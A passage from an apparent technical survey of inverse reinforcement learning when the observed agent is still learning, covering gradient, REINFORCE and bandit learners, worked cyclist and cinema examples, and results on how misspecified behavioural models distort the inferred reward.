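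θ_new − θ_old = α × (w₁ × ∇ψ₁ + w₂ × ∇ψ₂)

Everything here except the weights is something the observer can know or estimate. Each parameter gives one linear equation per update.

Suppose a cyclist has three routes to work and at first chooses each with probability 1/3. The policy has one parameter per route and converts the parameters to probabilities using the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. The derivative of a feature's average with respect to a route's parameter is the route's probability times the difference between the route's feature value and the average. The hill road takes 10 minutes and the average is 13, so the derivative of average minutes with respect to the hill road's parameter is 1/3 × (10 − 13) = −1.

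| Route | Minutes | Climb (tens of metres) | Effect on average minutes | Effect on average climb | Observed change in parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill road | 10 | 9 | −1 | 2 | −0.06 |
| River path | 16 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.02 |
| Main road | 13 | 0 | 0 | −1 | +0.08 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, dividing each change by 0.1 gives three equations for the weight on minutes, m, and the weight on climbing, c:

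−m + 2c = −0.6

m − c = −0.2

−c = 0.8

The third equation gives c = −0.8, and the second then gives m = −1. The first is redundant because the three changes always sum to zero under this kind of policy. The cyclist values each minute at −1 and each ten metres of climbing at −0.8, so they would ride up to 7.2 extra minutes to avoid the 90-metre hill. The observer learns this from one update, after which the cyclist still takes the hill road on 31% of trips.

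With noisy data and several updates, the equations no longer agree exactly. Ramponi and colleagues choose the weights with the smallest total squared error:

w = (sum over updates of α² × GᵀG)⁻¹ × (sum over updates of α × GᵀΔ)

G is the table of effects, with a row for each parameter and a column for each feature. Gᵀ is G with its rows and columns swapped, and Δ is the list of parameter changes. The first bracket has no inverse if two features always change together. For example, if every ten metres of climbing saved exactly one minute on every route, no one could tell from the updates whether the cyclist disliked climbing or liked short rides less than expected. The method also fails once the learner reaches the best policy, because the gradient is then zero and the updates stop.

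Noise is a more common difficulty. If the observer estimated the changes as −0.04, −0.02 and +0.06, they would infer weights of −0.8 for minutes and −0.6 for climbing. An error of 0.02 in a parameter becomes an error of 0.2 in a weight because the observer divides by the learning rate. Avoiding errors of that size takes a lot of data. After 5,000 trips under one policy, the standard error of each route's probability would still be about 0.007, enough to shift a parameter estimate by about 0.02. Ramponi and colleagues prove that errors in the estimated gradients can leave a bias that further updates do not remove, although the bias made no visible difference in their grid-world experiment.

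When the observer does not know the learning rates, Ramponi and colleagues estimate them together with the weights, fixing one set while solving for the other. Doubling the rates and halving the weights gives the same updates, so the observer can recover only the ratio between weights. For the cyclist, that ratio is enough to calculate the 7.2 minutes.

They also require every learning rate to be positive. With a rate of −0.1, the same three changes would give weights of +1 and +0.8, which describe a cyclist who loves long, steep rides but is learning to avoid them. This is the reversed learner again, and assuming a positive rate rules it out.

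In a grid world, Ramponi and colleagues recovered the reward from four kinds of learner, only one of which followed the gradient by design. The method of Jacq and colleagues failed on the gradient learner and needed more updates for two of the others. It had also failed earlier on the hopping robot, where Ramponi and colleagues' method found a good reward function. But the two methods started with different information. Ramponi and colleagues supplied two features, the distance the robot moved and the size of its actions, while the older method had to fit a neural network to the reward. Two well-chosen features rule out many mistakes, including a reward for lying on the ground.

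### Policies that change after every episode

To estimate a policy, Ramponi and colleagues need a batch of behaviour that it produced. Some learners change after every episode, so the observer gets only one short record of each policy. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, deal with this case and also drop the requirement that the reward be a weighted sum of known features. They assume that the learner uses REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, in this form:

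θ_new = θ_old + α × γᵗ × R(s′) × ∇ln π(a|s)

After taking action a at step t and arriving in state s′, the learner moves its parameters in the direction that makes a more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward. A negative reward makes the action less likely. If the observer knows the direction and the learning rate α, the observer can calculate the reward from the parameter change. Suppose α is 0.01, the gradient for one parameter is 0.5, and the parameter rises by 0.01 at the first step, where γᵗ = 1. The reward is then 0.01 / (0.01 × 0.5) = 2.

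To estimate the parameters, Sivakumar and colleagues group consecutive episodes into bundles and train a separate network to imitate the behaviour in each bundle. They treat the difference between the networks for neighbouring bundles as the learner's update. They then train another network to assign a reward to each state, so that the rewards and gradients together account for these differences.

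Bundling works only if the policy barely changes within a bundle, which is why they assume that the learning rate is small as well as known. Larger bundles contain more data but mix more policies. For a bundle of B episodes with T steps each, they bound the average squared error of the estimated policy by

4γ(B − 1)ε / (1 − γ) + 4 ln(|Π|/δ) / (BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)²

where ε is the largest change in the policy from one episode to the next, |Π| is the number of policies the learner could have, and δ sets how often the bound may fail. The middle term falls as the bundle grows, and the other two rise.

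This bound gives little support to the paper's experiment, which used γ = 0.999 and B = 15. At those values, the first term is about 56,000 × ε. The squared error cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00002. The proof also treats the policies in a bundle as independent, although each is an update of the previous one.

The experimental results were better than the bound would suggest. The learner crossed a grid of 49 squares towards a goal with a reward of 20, and other squares carried penalties of 2 to 5. An agent trained on the recovered reward earned 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for one trained on the true reward. The first 750 of the 5,000 episodes were enough to recover the rough shape of the reward function. The estimates varied most for squares that the learner seldom visited, such as the bottom left corner.

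Using the wrong network to imitate the learner caused larger errors. The learner's own network had 16 hidden units. Imitating it with 8 or 24 units made no difference, but with 32 the average fell to 46.9, and with an extra layer it fell to 52.2. An observer of an unfamiliar learner would not know which network to trust. Results from a grid this small also give little evidence of how the method would do with a large network, whose weights can differ greatly between two policies that behave alike.

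### Reconstructing an objective from many learners

Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, considers an observer who sees a learner's successive parameter estimates but knows nothing about the learner's surroundings. One motivating case is a hostile radar that adjusts its settings to track a target. Many learners run in turn, each starting from a random point and taking noisy gradient steps to increase the same unknown objective J(θ). The observer subtracts each estimate from the next and divides the difference by a step size to get a noisy gradient.

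Simply following these gradients would lead the observer to a peak of J, as it led the learners. To map the whole objective, the observer instead moves a point x of its own through the parameter space, using a method called passive Langevin dynamics. In one of Krishnamurthy's versions, each step is

x_new = x + μ × K(θ − x) × (c / (2 × p(x))) × g + √μ × random noise

where g is the latest gradient, θ is the place where the learner computed it, and μ is the observer's step size. The method is passive because the observer cannot choose θ. The weight K is large when θ is close to x and almost zero when it is far away, so the observer mostly ignores gradients from elsewhere. Dividing by p(x), the density of the learners' starting points, stops popular regions from counting too much. The noise keeps the point from settling on a peak.

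In the limit of small steps and a narrow K, the point spends time at each x in proportion to exp(c × J(x)), where c is the learner's step size divided by μ. The observer can therefore estimate J from the logarithm of a histogram of the point's positions. If c = 1 and the point spends 7.39 times as long near one value of x as near another, J is higher at the first value by ln 7.39 ≈ 2. An observer who doesn't know the learner's step size can recover J only up to a scale factor.

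This method recovers J, the performance of each parameter setting, rather than a reward for each state or action. The observer does not need the transition probabilities because J already includes their effects. For the same reason, the observer could not use J to predict what the learner would do in a different environment.

The method is also slow when there are many parameters. In one example with 124 parameters, the point hardly moves because nearly every gradient comes from too far away to affect it. Krishnamurthy offers a variant that does not need p and averages a large pool of gradients at each step, giving nearer ones more weight. The guarantees for both versions cover only behavior in the limit, not how much data an observer needs.

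### Learners that explore

Changes in a gradient learner's policy reveal its rewards. In a bandit, the order of the learner's choices can be enough. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) call estimating the average rewards from the choices alone the inverse bandit problem. A learner has to try machines other than the best one, and it gives up on a very bad machine sooner than on one that is nearly as good as the best. An expert would play the best machine every time, so its choices wouldn't show how bad the others are. Guo and colleagues note that Russell's original 1998 statement of inverse reinforcement learning already asked about inferring rewards "by observation during, rather than after, learning".

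They assume that the learner uses one of two standard algorithms. The better known is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. For each machine, the learner adds a margin to the average payout so far, and it plays the machine with the highest total. In the most efficient version they study, the margin is

margin = √(2 × ln T / n)

where T is the planned number of plays and n is the number of times the learner has tried that machine. A machine that the learner has seldom tried has a wide margin, so it gets another chance even if its average is low.

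The observer looks for the last time the learner played the worse machine before returning to the best one. When it played the worse machine, that machine had the higher total. When it switched back, the best machine did. The two totals must have been almost equal in between, so

average of best + margin of best ≈ average of worse + margin of worse

and therefore

gap between the averages ≈ margin of worse − margin of best

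The observer can calculate both margins by counting plays. For the machines that pay with probability 0.8 and 0.2, with T equal to 10,000, if the learner had played the better machine 9,000 times and the worse one 44 times at the last switch, the margins would be 0.045 and 0.647. The difference between them gives an estimated gap of 0.602, compared with a true gap of 0.6.

The second algorithm, successive elimination, plays all the remaining machines in rotation and drops a machine when its average is two margins below the best average. The two machines' margins are equal at that point, so the gap between them is about twice the margin. An observer who does not know the constant in the margin can still recover the gaps up to a common scale under either algorithm, and so can tell that one machine is, for example, twice as far from the best as another.

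A simpler approach would estimate the gap from the total number of times the learner plays a worse machine, which is about ln T / gap² for an efficient learner. This total lacks information contained in the timing of the last switch, and Guo and colleagues show that the error does not shrink, however long the learner plays, unless the observer knows the exact constant for each machine.

However good the method, the learner's own experience limits what its choices can reveal. After 44 plays of a machine that pays with probability 0.2, even someone who had seen every payout would have a standard error of 0.4 / √44 = 0.06. Guo and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind for any learning algorithm and any way of estimating the rewards. For a bandit whose machines pay 1 or 0 with average rewards between 0.25 and 0.75, there is always another bandit such that, in at least one of the two, the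 expected error is at least

(1/16) × 1/√n

where n is the expected number of times the learner tries the worse machine in the first bandit, and is at least 1. Knowing the learning rule exactly does not help the observer get below this limit. Their own estimates come close to it, with an error of at most a constant times √(ln(n√K) / n) for K machines.

This means that a very efficient learner reveals little. It tries a worse machine only about ln T / gap² times, and putting that number in place of n gives an error that falls no faster than

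gap / √(ln T)

Increasing T from a thousand to a million doubles ln T but reduces this quantity by only 29%. Halving the quantity would require increasing T from a thousand to a trillion. Machines with large gaps are also the hardest to measure, because the learner stops playing them first.

An observer can learn more from a learner that loses more reward while exploring. With two machines, the number of times the learner plays the worse one, n, equals the regret divided by the gap, so the observer's error is roughly √(gap / regret). Cutting the error to a tenth requires the learner to lose a hundred times as much reward. When Guo and colleagues widened the margins in simulations to make learners explore more, the squared error fell in inverse proportion to the regret, as the theory predicts.

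Exploration helps an observer infer the rewards only if it depends on them. A learner could choose at random for a fixed number of plays and then stick to the machine with the highest average reward. Its regret per play would still tend to zero, but an observer could learn from its choices only which machine it had settled on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that an observer who knows only that a learner has no regret can find the best action but not the sizes of the rewards.

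The UCB rule is a doubtful model of people, who often choose partly at random, and Guo and colleagues leave randomised learners as an open problem. The rule is more reasonable for automated experiments, where engineers have picked the algorithm. In a test based on real and simulated battery data, Guo and colleagues ran a UCB search over 20 ways of charging a battery and estimated the battery lifetime for each from the order of the trials. The estimates improved as the search went on. A laboratory with only a log of such a search could compare the rejected charging methods without rerunning the experiments.

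### What the observer must know

| Method | Assumed learning rule | What the observer sees | What it must know in advance | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacq and colleagues | Soft policy improvement | Successive policies, or samples of behaviour from each | γ and β; transition probabilities for the exact version | Reward function, up to potential shaping |
| Ramponi and colleagues | Gradient ascent with positive learning rates | Policy parameters, or samples of behaviour from each policy | Reward features, γ and the form of the policy | Feature weights, up to scale if the learning rates are unknown |
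| Sivakumar and colleagues | REINFORCE with a small learning rate | All states and actions during learning | The learning rate, γ and roughly the right network for the policy | Reward for each state, most reliably for states the learner often visits |
| Krishnamurthy | Noisy gradient ascent by many learners | Successive parameter estimates | Density of starting points, except in the pooled variant | Performance of each parameter setting, up to scale and a constant |
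| Guo and colleagues | UCB or successive elimination | Choices in order, without payouts | T and the formula for the margin | Gap between each option and the best, up to a common scale if the margin's constant is unknown |

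## How far a wrong assumption shifts the inferred goal

All of these methods return an answer even when the assumed learning rule is wrong. If a cyclist does not follow a gradient, an observer could still apply the gradient equations to the cyclist's choices and get weights for minutes and climbing, and more data would not correct them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of misspecification. Statistical misspecification means that the observer's networks cannot represent the agent's policy or values, which a larger network may fix. Behavioural misspecification means that the agent does not choose in the way the observer assumes, so the observer can infer a well-defined reward function that is not the agent's.

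### A distance between goals

Skalse and Abate treat a behavioural model as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Suppose an agent with reward function R behaves according to a model g, while the observer assumes a different model, f. The observer sees the policy g(R) and looks for a reward function R̂ that would produce it under f:

f(R̂) = g(R)

The assumed model f is ε-robust to misspecification with the agent's actual model g if the inferred reward R̂ is within ε of the true reward R for every R. The definition also requires the error to stay within ε when the agent does follow f, and f must be able to produce every policy that g can produce.

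To use this definition, the observer needs a distance between reward functions. Adding up squared differences would be misleading. Multiplying every reward by 100 gives a large difference but the same preferences, while rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together and describe opposite ones. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance from *STARC* (2023). It first removes the differences that never affect how a reward function ranks policies. Among all the versions of R that potential shaping and S′-redistribution can produce, let c(R) be the smallest, where size means the square root of the sum of the squared rewards. Dividing c(R) by its size gives a standardised version, s(R), and the distance is

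d(R₁, R₂) = 0.5 × size of (s(R₁) − s(R₂))

The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward function under which every policy is equally good is 0.5 away from any real preference. (Skalse and Abate also give about 0.5 for two unrelated reward functions, but if their standardised versions are at right angles, the formula gives 0.71.)

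In a bandit, shaping can only add the same number to every action, so c(R) is what remains after subtracting the average. The cyclist who values each minute at −1 and each ten metres of climbing at −0.8 has these rewards:

| | Hill road | River path | Main road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −17.2 | −16.0 | −13.0 |
| After subtracting the average, −15.4 | −1.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| After dividing by the size, 3.06 | −0.59 | −0.20 | 0.78 |

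Suppose a newcomer with the same tastes barely knows the other two routes and takes the hill road on 90% of trips and each of the others on 5%. An observer who assumes settled Boltzmann choice with β = 1 infers that the hill road is worth ln(0.90 / 0.05) = 2.89 more than either alternative. The standardised rewards are then 0.82, −0.41 and −0.41, so the inferred goal is 0.93 from the true one.

The distance also limits how much harm an assistant could do with the wrong reward function. If the assistant replaces one policy with another that looks at least as good under R₂, the loss measured by R₁ is at most

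U × (value of the best policy − value of the worst policy) × d(R₁, R₂)

where U is a constant for the environment. There is a matching lower bound, so whenever the distance is large, some apparent improvement would be costly.

### Learners as behavioural models

Skalse and Abate's definition of a behavioural model also applies to learners. Once the observer fixes what a learner has done and seen by step t, the learner's policy at that step depends only on its reward function. This mapping from reward function to policy is therefore a behavioural model, and an observer who assumes the learner has finished learning is using a different one.

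How far a wrong assumption shifts the inferred goal depends on the learner and on t. Before its first experience, a learner with equal estimates chooses at random, regardless of what it wants, so the observer infers that it has no preference, and the error is 0.5.

The cyclist who follows the gradient is an easier case. After one update, the parameters for the three routes are −0.06, −0.02 and 0.08, exactly one-thirtieth of the numbers in the second row of the table. An observer who mistakes this cyclist for a settled Boltzmann chooser infers preferences 30 times too weak, but gets the trade-off between minutes and climbing right, so the distance is 0. Later updates distort the ratios because each parameter changes in proportion to how often the cyclist takes that route, but even with a learning rate of 1 instead of 0.1, the distance is only 0.08 after three updates.

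In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) consider agents that take every action with nonzero probability. They prove that an observer who assumes Boltzmann choice is sure to identify the best policies correctly if and only if the agent's most likely actions in every state are the best ones, whatever its goal. The gradient-following cyclist meets this condition after one update, when the main road is already the most likely route, but the newcomer does not. The assumption that the agent always takes the best action, by contrast, is not robust to any misspecification.

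These results apply when the observer knows the learner's whole policy at one moment. In practice, the observer often sees only one action before the policy changes, and has to combine many actions from different policies.

### Small errors that can matter a great deal

A wrong β is the only error that Skalse and Abate found harmless. If a person chooses with β = 4 and the observer assumes β = 2, the inferred rewards are twice as large as the true ones, so they still rank all policies correctly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reaches a similar conclusion for agents that get a bonus for randomness, as long as the rescaled reward stays within the range the observer allows. Both results assume that β is the same in every state. But a learner may choose more consistently at junctions it has passed many times than at new ones, in which case no single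 β describes it.

Skalse and Abate proved that assuming even a slightly wrong discount rate rules out any guarantee better than 0.5, except in environments where actions have no effect on what happens next. This holds for every model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, which includes all the standard models. Estimates of how people discount future rewards vary widely, so an observer will rarely have exactly the right rate.

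In the cinema example, the error comes from assuming the wrong discount factor γ. The person discounts with γ = 0.9 and values staying in at 7 and the trip at 8. An observer who assumes γ = 0.8 must therefore infer rewards that satisfy bus + 0.8 × film = 8.

| Inferred reward for the bus | Inferred reward for the film | Value of the trip at γ = 0.8 | Value of the trip at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
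| 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| 24 | −20 | 8 | 6 |

The reward functions in both rows fit the behaviour perfectly under the observer's assumption. At the person's real discount rate, the second favours staying in, which is the opposite of what they want. There is only one decision, so the distance is 1.

If the observer had assumed 0.899 instead of 0.8, the film would have to be worth less than −1,000 for the same reversal. The theorem allows such values because it covers every reward function. If the observer could rule out any film worth less than −100, that error of 0.001 could not cause the reversal. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the rewards in this way, but warn that the restricted set must still contain the true reward function.

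They proved a similar result for a wrong model of the environment's transitions, where the error can be large even without extreme rewards. In a version of their example, an agent walks on a grid that wraps around at the edges. It thinks the floor is slippery, so that a step to the right ends up right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One possible reward function gives 1 for any movement to the right, straight or diagonal, and −1 for any movement to the left. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal on that side, with the signs reversed on the left. On a slippery floor, a step to the right is worth 1 on average under both, since (−1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1, so the agent behaves the same way with either goal. On a dry floor, the first goal favours going right and the second favours going left. An observer who knows that the floor is dry uses the wrong model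 if they assume that an agent still learning about the floor knows this too.

Skalse and Abate also considered observers whose model predicts nearly the right policy for every reward function. Such small errors are guaranteed to have little effect on the inferred goal only if very different goals always produce noticeably different policies under the model. They proved that no continuous model meets this condition. A model is continuous if a small change in the rewards makes a small change in the policy. For example, with β = 2, someone who values apples at 0.01 and bananas at −0.01 chooses apples with probability 0.51, and someone with the opposite values chooses them with probability 0.49. These policies are almost identical, even though the goals are at distance 1.

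That result is less alarming than it sounds, because confusing the two people loses either of them only 0.02 reward per choice. The distance doesn't reflect this because it ignores how strong a preference is. Excluding reward functions with small values doesn't help, since rewards of 100.01 and 99.99 describe the same weak preference. Excluding people whose preference is weak after any shaping is removed would rule out this pair.

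### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They represent the goal as a list of parameters, such as the reward for reaching a target. The observer chooses the parameters that make the observed actions most likely, and the error is the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

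Hong and colleagues show that when actions are continuous, a model can be arbitrarily close to a person's actual policy and still lead to an inferred goal whose squared error is more than half the largest possible. For any data and any assumed model, there is a possible person for whom this happens. That person's policy differs from the model only in tiny intervals around the actions in the data. For example, someone who prefers low numbers between 0 and 1 might have a strong urge to choose numbers extremely close to 1. An observer who sees a single choice of 1 concludes that the person prefers high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider this worst case unlikely in practice because the person's quirks have to match the data exactly.

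They then prove that the error stays in proportion under a condition called strong log-concavity. For every action, a graph of the logarithm of its probability against a goal parameter must bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least some number c. The expected squared error is then at most

(2 / c) × average divergence between the person's policy and the assumed one

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler measure and the average covers the states the person visits. Roughly, the condition means that if a higher reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, an even higher one cannot make vanilla more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a small grid in which a natural policy breaks it. Going up is best when the goal parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between, so a step up could mean a low value or a high one.

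Even where the condition holds, the multiplier 2 / c can be enormous. For a Boltzmann choice between two buttons with β = 2, it is 28 if the rewards differ by at most 2, and about 11,000 if they can differ by 5. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that results from a wrong belief about transitions:

2 × number of actions × largest reward / (1 − γ)² × error in the transition probabilities

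In their own grids, which have five actions, a top reward of 3 and γ = 0.98, the bound multiplies the error by 75,000. These bounds show that improving the model will eventually improve the inference, but not that an ordinary model is good enough.

The disagreement with Skalse and Abate is partly about assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify a single best reward function if the model were right. This assumption excludes potential shaping, the reason a wrong discount rate is so dangerous in the cinema example. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate it, and that nobody knows how often strong log-concavity holds.

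The errors were mild in Hong and colleagues' experiments. They simulated people moving on a grid who underestimated how often they would slip, or who cared too little about later rewards. The observer inferred the reward for reaching a goal square, and the error in that reward grew at most in proportion to the difference between the person's actual policy and the one the observer assumed. They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad and the observer has to infer the pad's location. One set of simulated players had trained for only part of the time needed to play well, but the observer assumed they were nearly optimal.

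Hong and colleagues then collected flights from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a network to imitate the pooled flights and gave the observer a series of models that mixed this human policy with a near-optimal one. The more of the human policy they mixed in, the more accurately the observer located the pad. This is encouraging, but they improved the model using data on how these people actually fly, which an observer of an unfamiliar person doesn't have. Pooling the flights also treats the ten people as a single player with a fixed policy, so the experiment does not test whether the observer can follow someone who is still learning.

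### What a learner reveals

Giles and Chan, whose observer runs one simulated learner for each candidate reward function, compared learners with settled Boltzmann agents. They were surprised to find that a learner can reveal more. In one of their examples, two buttons give an apple and a banana, but each gives the wrong fruit with probability ε. A settled person knows these probabilities. As ε approaches 0.5, the choice of button matters less and less, so it says little about the person's taste. A learner reacts to the fruit that actually came out, and either returns to that button or tries the other one. With β = 2 and fruits worth +1 and −1, the observer's best guess after two presses is right with these probabilities:

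| Probability of the wrong fruit | Settled person | Learner who starts from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.982 | 0.881 |
| 0.25 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| 0.4 | 0.690 | 0.881 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.881 |

Giles and Chan also tested whether observing a learner could resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping. They built an environment with four states and three actions, and used shaping to turn one reward function into four. A settled Boltzmann agent behaves the same way under all four, so watching it did not change the observer's prior. With a learner at β = 5, the probability the observer assigned to the true reward function approached 1 over 500 episodes.

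Suppose the film at the cinema is worth 10 and the café next door is worth 8, or, after shaping, 0 and −2. Someone who already knows these values chooses the film with probability 0.982 in both cases. A learner who starts with estimates of 0 and happens to try the café first will almost certainly go back if it was worth 8, because it now looks far better than the untried film. If the café was worth −2, the learner tries the film next time with probability 0.982.

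This extra information depends on knowing the learner's starting estimates. Someone who values the café at 8 but begins by expecting 10 from both places will also switch to the film with probability 0.982. An observer who doesn't know the starting estimates cannot tell this person from someone who values the café at −2 and began at 0. Skalse and Abate's theorem on discount rates applies only to models that shaping leaves unchanged, so it does not cover learners with fixed starting estimates, like those in this example.

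A more natural test used a grid of 25 squares with one hole and two reward squares, each worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, which gave 25 equally likely candidate reward functions. The agent sometimes slipped sideways. With β = 2, a Q-learner could reveal more than a settled agent, but with β = 10 the settled agent revealed more. In a further test on small random environments, each episode from a learner was less informative than one from a settled agent, but the learner's whole record was more informative than the settled agent's. The settled agent keeps repeating the same good route, while the learner's reactions also give information about poorer routes.

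### Mistaking one learner for another

Giles and Chan used the same grid to test an observer with the wrong model of how the agent learns. When the observer treated a Q-learner as settled, it gave the true reward function a probability barely above the 4% prior, even after 181 episodes. Treating a settled agent as a learner was about as bad.

The first episodes distorted the inferred goal most. In the fruit example with reliable buttons, a newcomer's first press is a 50/50 guess, but an observer who thinks the person knows the buttons treats it as evidence with odds of about 55 to 1 (0.982 to 0.018). Later episodes were more informative as the learner approached the policy the observer expected. Giles and Chan see this as a reason to let people practise before researchers collect their demonstrations, as some already do.

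They also tested an observer who knew that the agent was learning but had one parameter wrong. The parameter, λ, sets how far a learner relies on the rewards it went on to receive instead of its own estimate of the next state:

target = reward + γ × (λ × target for the next step + (1 − λ) × estimated value of the next state)

The learner moves its estimate for an action towards this target. Suppose someone with an estimate of 0 for being at the cinema takes the bus there for the first time and watches the film. With λ = 0, the target for the bus is −1, because the film has not yet affected that estimate. The target is 3.5 with λ = 0.5 and 8 with λ = 1, so these learners will have different estimates for the bus the next evening.

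Even so, the observer did fairly well. When the true λ was 0.5, the observer gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20%, five times the prior, for every assumed λ from 0 to 0.8. At 20%, though, it would still think the true reward function was probably wrong. Only the most extreme mismatches did about as badly as ignoring learning. The mistake was also limited, because the observer had the right choice rule, β and starting estimates, and knew that good outcomes raise an estimate.

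The error grew gradually with Hong and colleagues' partly trained players, unlike in the result for learners treated as settled, but the two experiments tested different mistakes. Each of Hong and colleagues' players had stopped learning before producing any data, so the observer was wrong about its skill but right that its policy was fixed. The answers were also scored differently, by squared error in one experiment and by the probability given to the true reward function in the other. If the true rewards are 4 and 1, an observer who is sure they are 3 and 1 has a small squared error but gives the true reward function a probability near 0.

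Giles and Chan simulated all of their learners. With real people, nobody knows the true reward function or learning rule, so there would be nothing to check the inference against.

### Biases and unnoticed options

Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that most models of human error keep the policy fixed over time. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared eight such models. Their simulated people were noisy, short-sighted, too optimistic, too confident in their control over chance, or biased in some other way. Each bias changes one part of the calculation a perfect planner would use. The observer tried to identify one of 64 reward functions in random environments with ten states.

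The observer's score was its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. Biases raised the loss far more when the observer treated people as Boltzmann-rational than when it modelled the biases correctly. In some cases, the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior.

In one of their grids, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. A Boltzmann-rational person would do this only if the distant reward were not much larger. An observer who assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational therefore becomes confident that the distant reward is modest, even though the person's behaviour contains no information about it.

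An agent's short-sightedness can even make its goal easier to infer, if the observer models it correctly. In a driving simulation with four candidate reward functions, a car that planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever its preferred speed. The observer's log loss was 1.383, almost the same as the 1.386 from a uniform guess among the four. Cars that planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake if their reward function put enough weight on speed. The loss fell to 0.690, as if the observer typically gave the true reward function a probability of 0.5.

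Chan and colleagues also found that the model of a bias need not be exact. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann choice. Some simulated people discounted later rewards too heavily, while others ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps. Mistaking one of these similar biases for the other still worked better than assuming no short-sightedness.

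Another common mistake is to assume that a person considered an option they had not noticed. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in bright packaging because they missed a plain packet that was cheaper and contained more. A robot that thinks the shopper saw both packets concludes that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. A robot could make the same mistake about a cyclist who has not found the way round the hill.

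Errors about which options a person considered can cancel out. Freedman and colleagues proved that the expected loss is zero if the person would make the same choice from the set they considered as from the set the observer assumes, and the observer is as likely to imagine too few options as too many. In simulations on grids with patches of lava, the median loss was zero for every type of error tested. By far the largest losses came when the observer wrongly thought the person had considered the best option, and each set also contained options missing from the other. At worst, the observer took the person's choice for the worst one available and shifted its estimate strongly towards the opposite of the true goal.

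### Which errors are mild

The theorems and the experiments are compatible. Skalse and Abate ask whether any reward function could badly mislead the observer, so a single case is enough to rule out a guarantee. The experiments measure typical results for small sets of candidates, such as 25 combinations of two rewards between 0 and 4. Few of these sets would contain a reward function like the one in which a film is worth −1,000 and a bus ride offsets it.

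| What the observer gets wrong | Worst case | Result in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| β | Ranks all policies correctly | Not tested alone |
| Discount rate | Distance of 0.5 or more | Error grew at most in proportion when one number was unknown (Hong and colleagues); often better than assuming Boltzmann choice (Chan and colleagues) |
| Beliefs about the environment | Distance of 0.5 or more | Error grew at most in proportion when one number was unknown (Hong and colleagues) |
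| λ, with the rest of the learning rule right | No specific theorem | Often 20% or more on the true reward function, from a prior of 4% (Giles and Chan) |
| Whether the agent is still learning | Distance of at least 0.5 before the first experience | Barely above the 4% prior (Giles and Chan) |
| Type of bias | Depends on the bias | Sometimes worse than the prior (Chan and colleagues) |
| Options the person considered | Opposite of the true goal | Usually no loss, occasionally a very large one (Freedman and colleagues) |

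What the milder errors have in common is that the observer misjudges how strong the evidence is but not which goal it favours. This can be calculated. If a person prefers bananas, the average evidence for bananas from each choice is

sum over actions of (true probability of the action) × ln(assumed probability if they prefer bananas / assumed probability if they prefer apples)

At the two unmarked buttons, a banana-lover who gets an apple first switches with probability 0.881. If the observer knows the learning rule and β = 2, each such choice adds an average of 1.52 to the natural log-odds that the person prefers bananas. If the observer assumes β = 1, each choice adds 0.76, so the observer needs twice as many choices to become equally confident. If the observer gets the sign of the update wrong, thinking the person tires of what they enjoy, each choice subtracts 1.52. After ten choices,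 the observer with the wrong β typically favours bananas by about 2,000 to 1, while the observer with the wrong sign favours apples by about 4 million to 1 and, on average, grows more confident with further choices.

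## Inference that assumes only that the agent learns well

An observer can avoid choosing the sign of the update, or any other detail of the learning rule, by assuming only that the agent does well by its own standards. One way to make this precise is to assume that the agent has low regret over the whole record. Many learning rules have this property, including both of the bandit algorithms that Guo and colleagues invert. Someone who presses the banana button 990 times in 1,000 probably prefers bananas, whichever of these rules they follow. Because the observer assumes less, the answer is weaker. It is often a feasible reward set, which contains every reward function compatible with the data and the assumption.

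### Bids with little regret

Search engines auction the advertising space beside their results. Each advertiser bids an amount per click and pays only when someone clicks, and higher bids win better positions. The search engine sees the bids but does not know what a click is worth to the advertiser. Economists usually infer this value by assuming that the bids are in equilibrium, so that each advertiser is already bidding as well as possible against the others. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, consider this unrealistic in a market where advertisers constantly launch new campaigns and adjust old ones. They assume instead that an advertiser's average regret is at most some number ε.

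Suppose a click is worth v to the advertiser. If the advertiser had made the same bid throughout, the average number of clicks would have changed by ΔP and the average payment by ΔC. The search engine can calculate both changes by rerunning the auctions with the other bid. The advertiser's regret is at most ε if, for every fixed bid,

v × ΔP ≤ ΔC + ε

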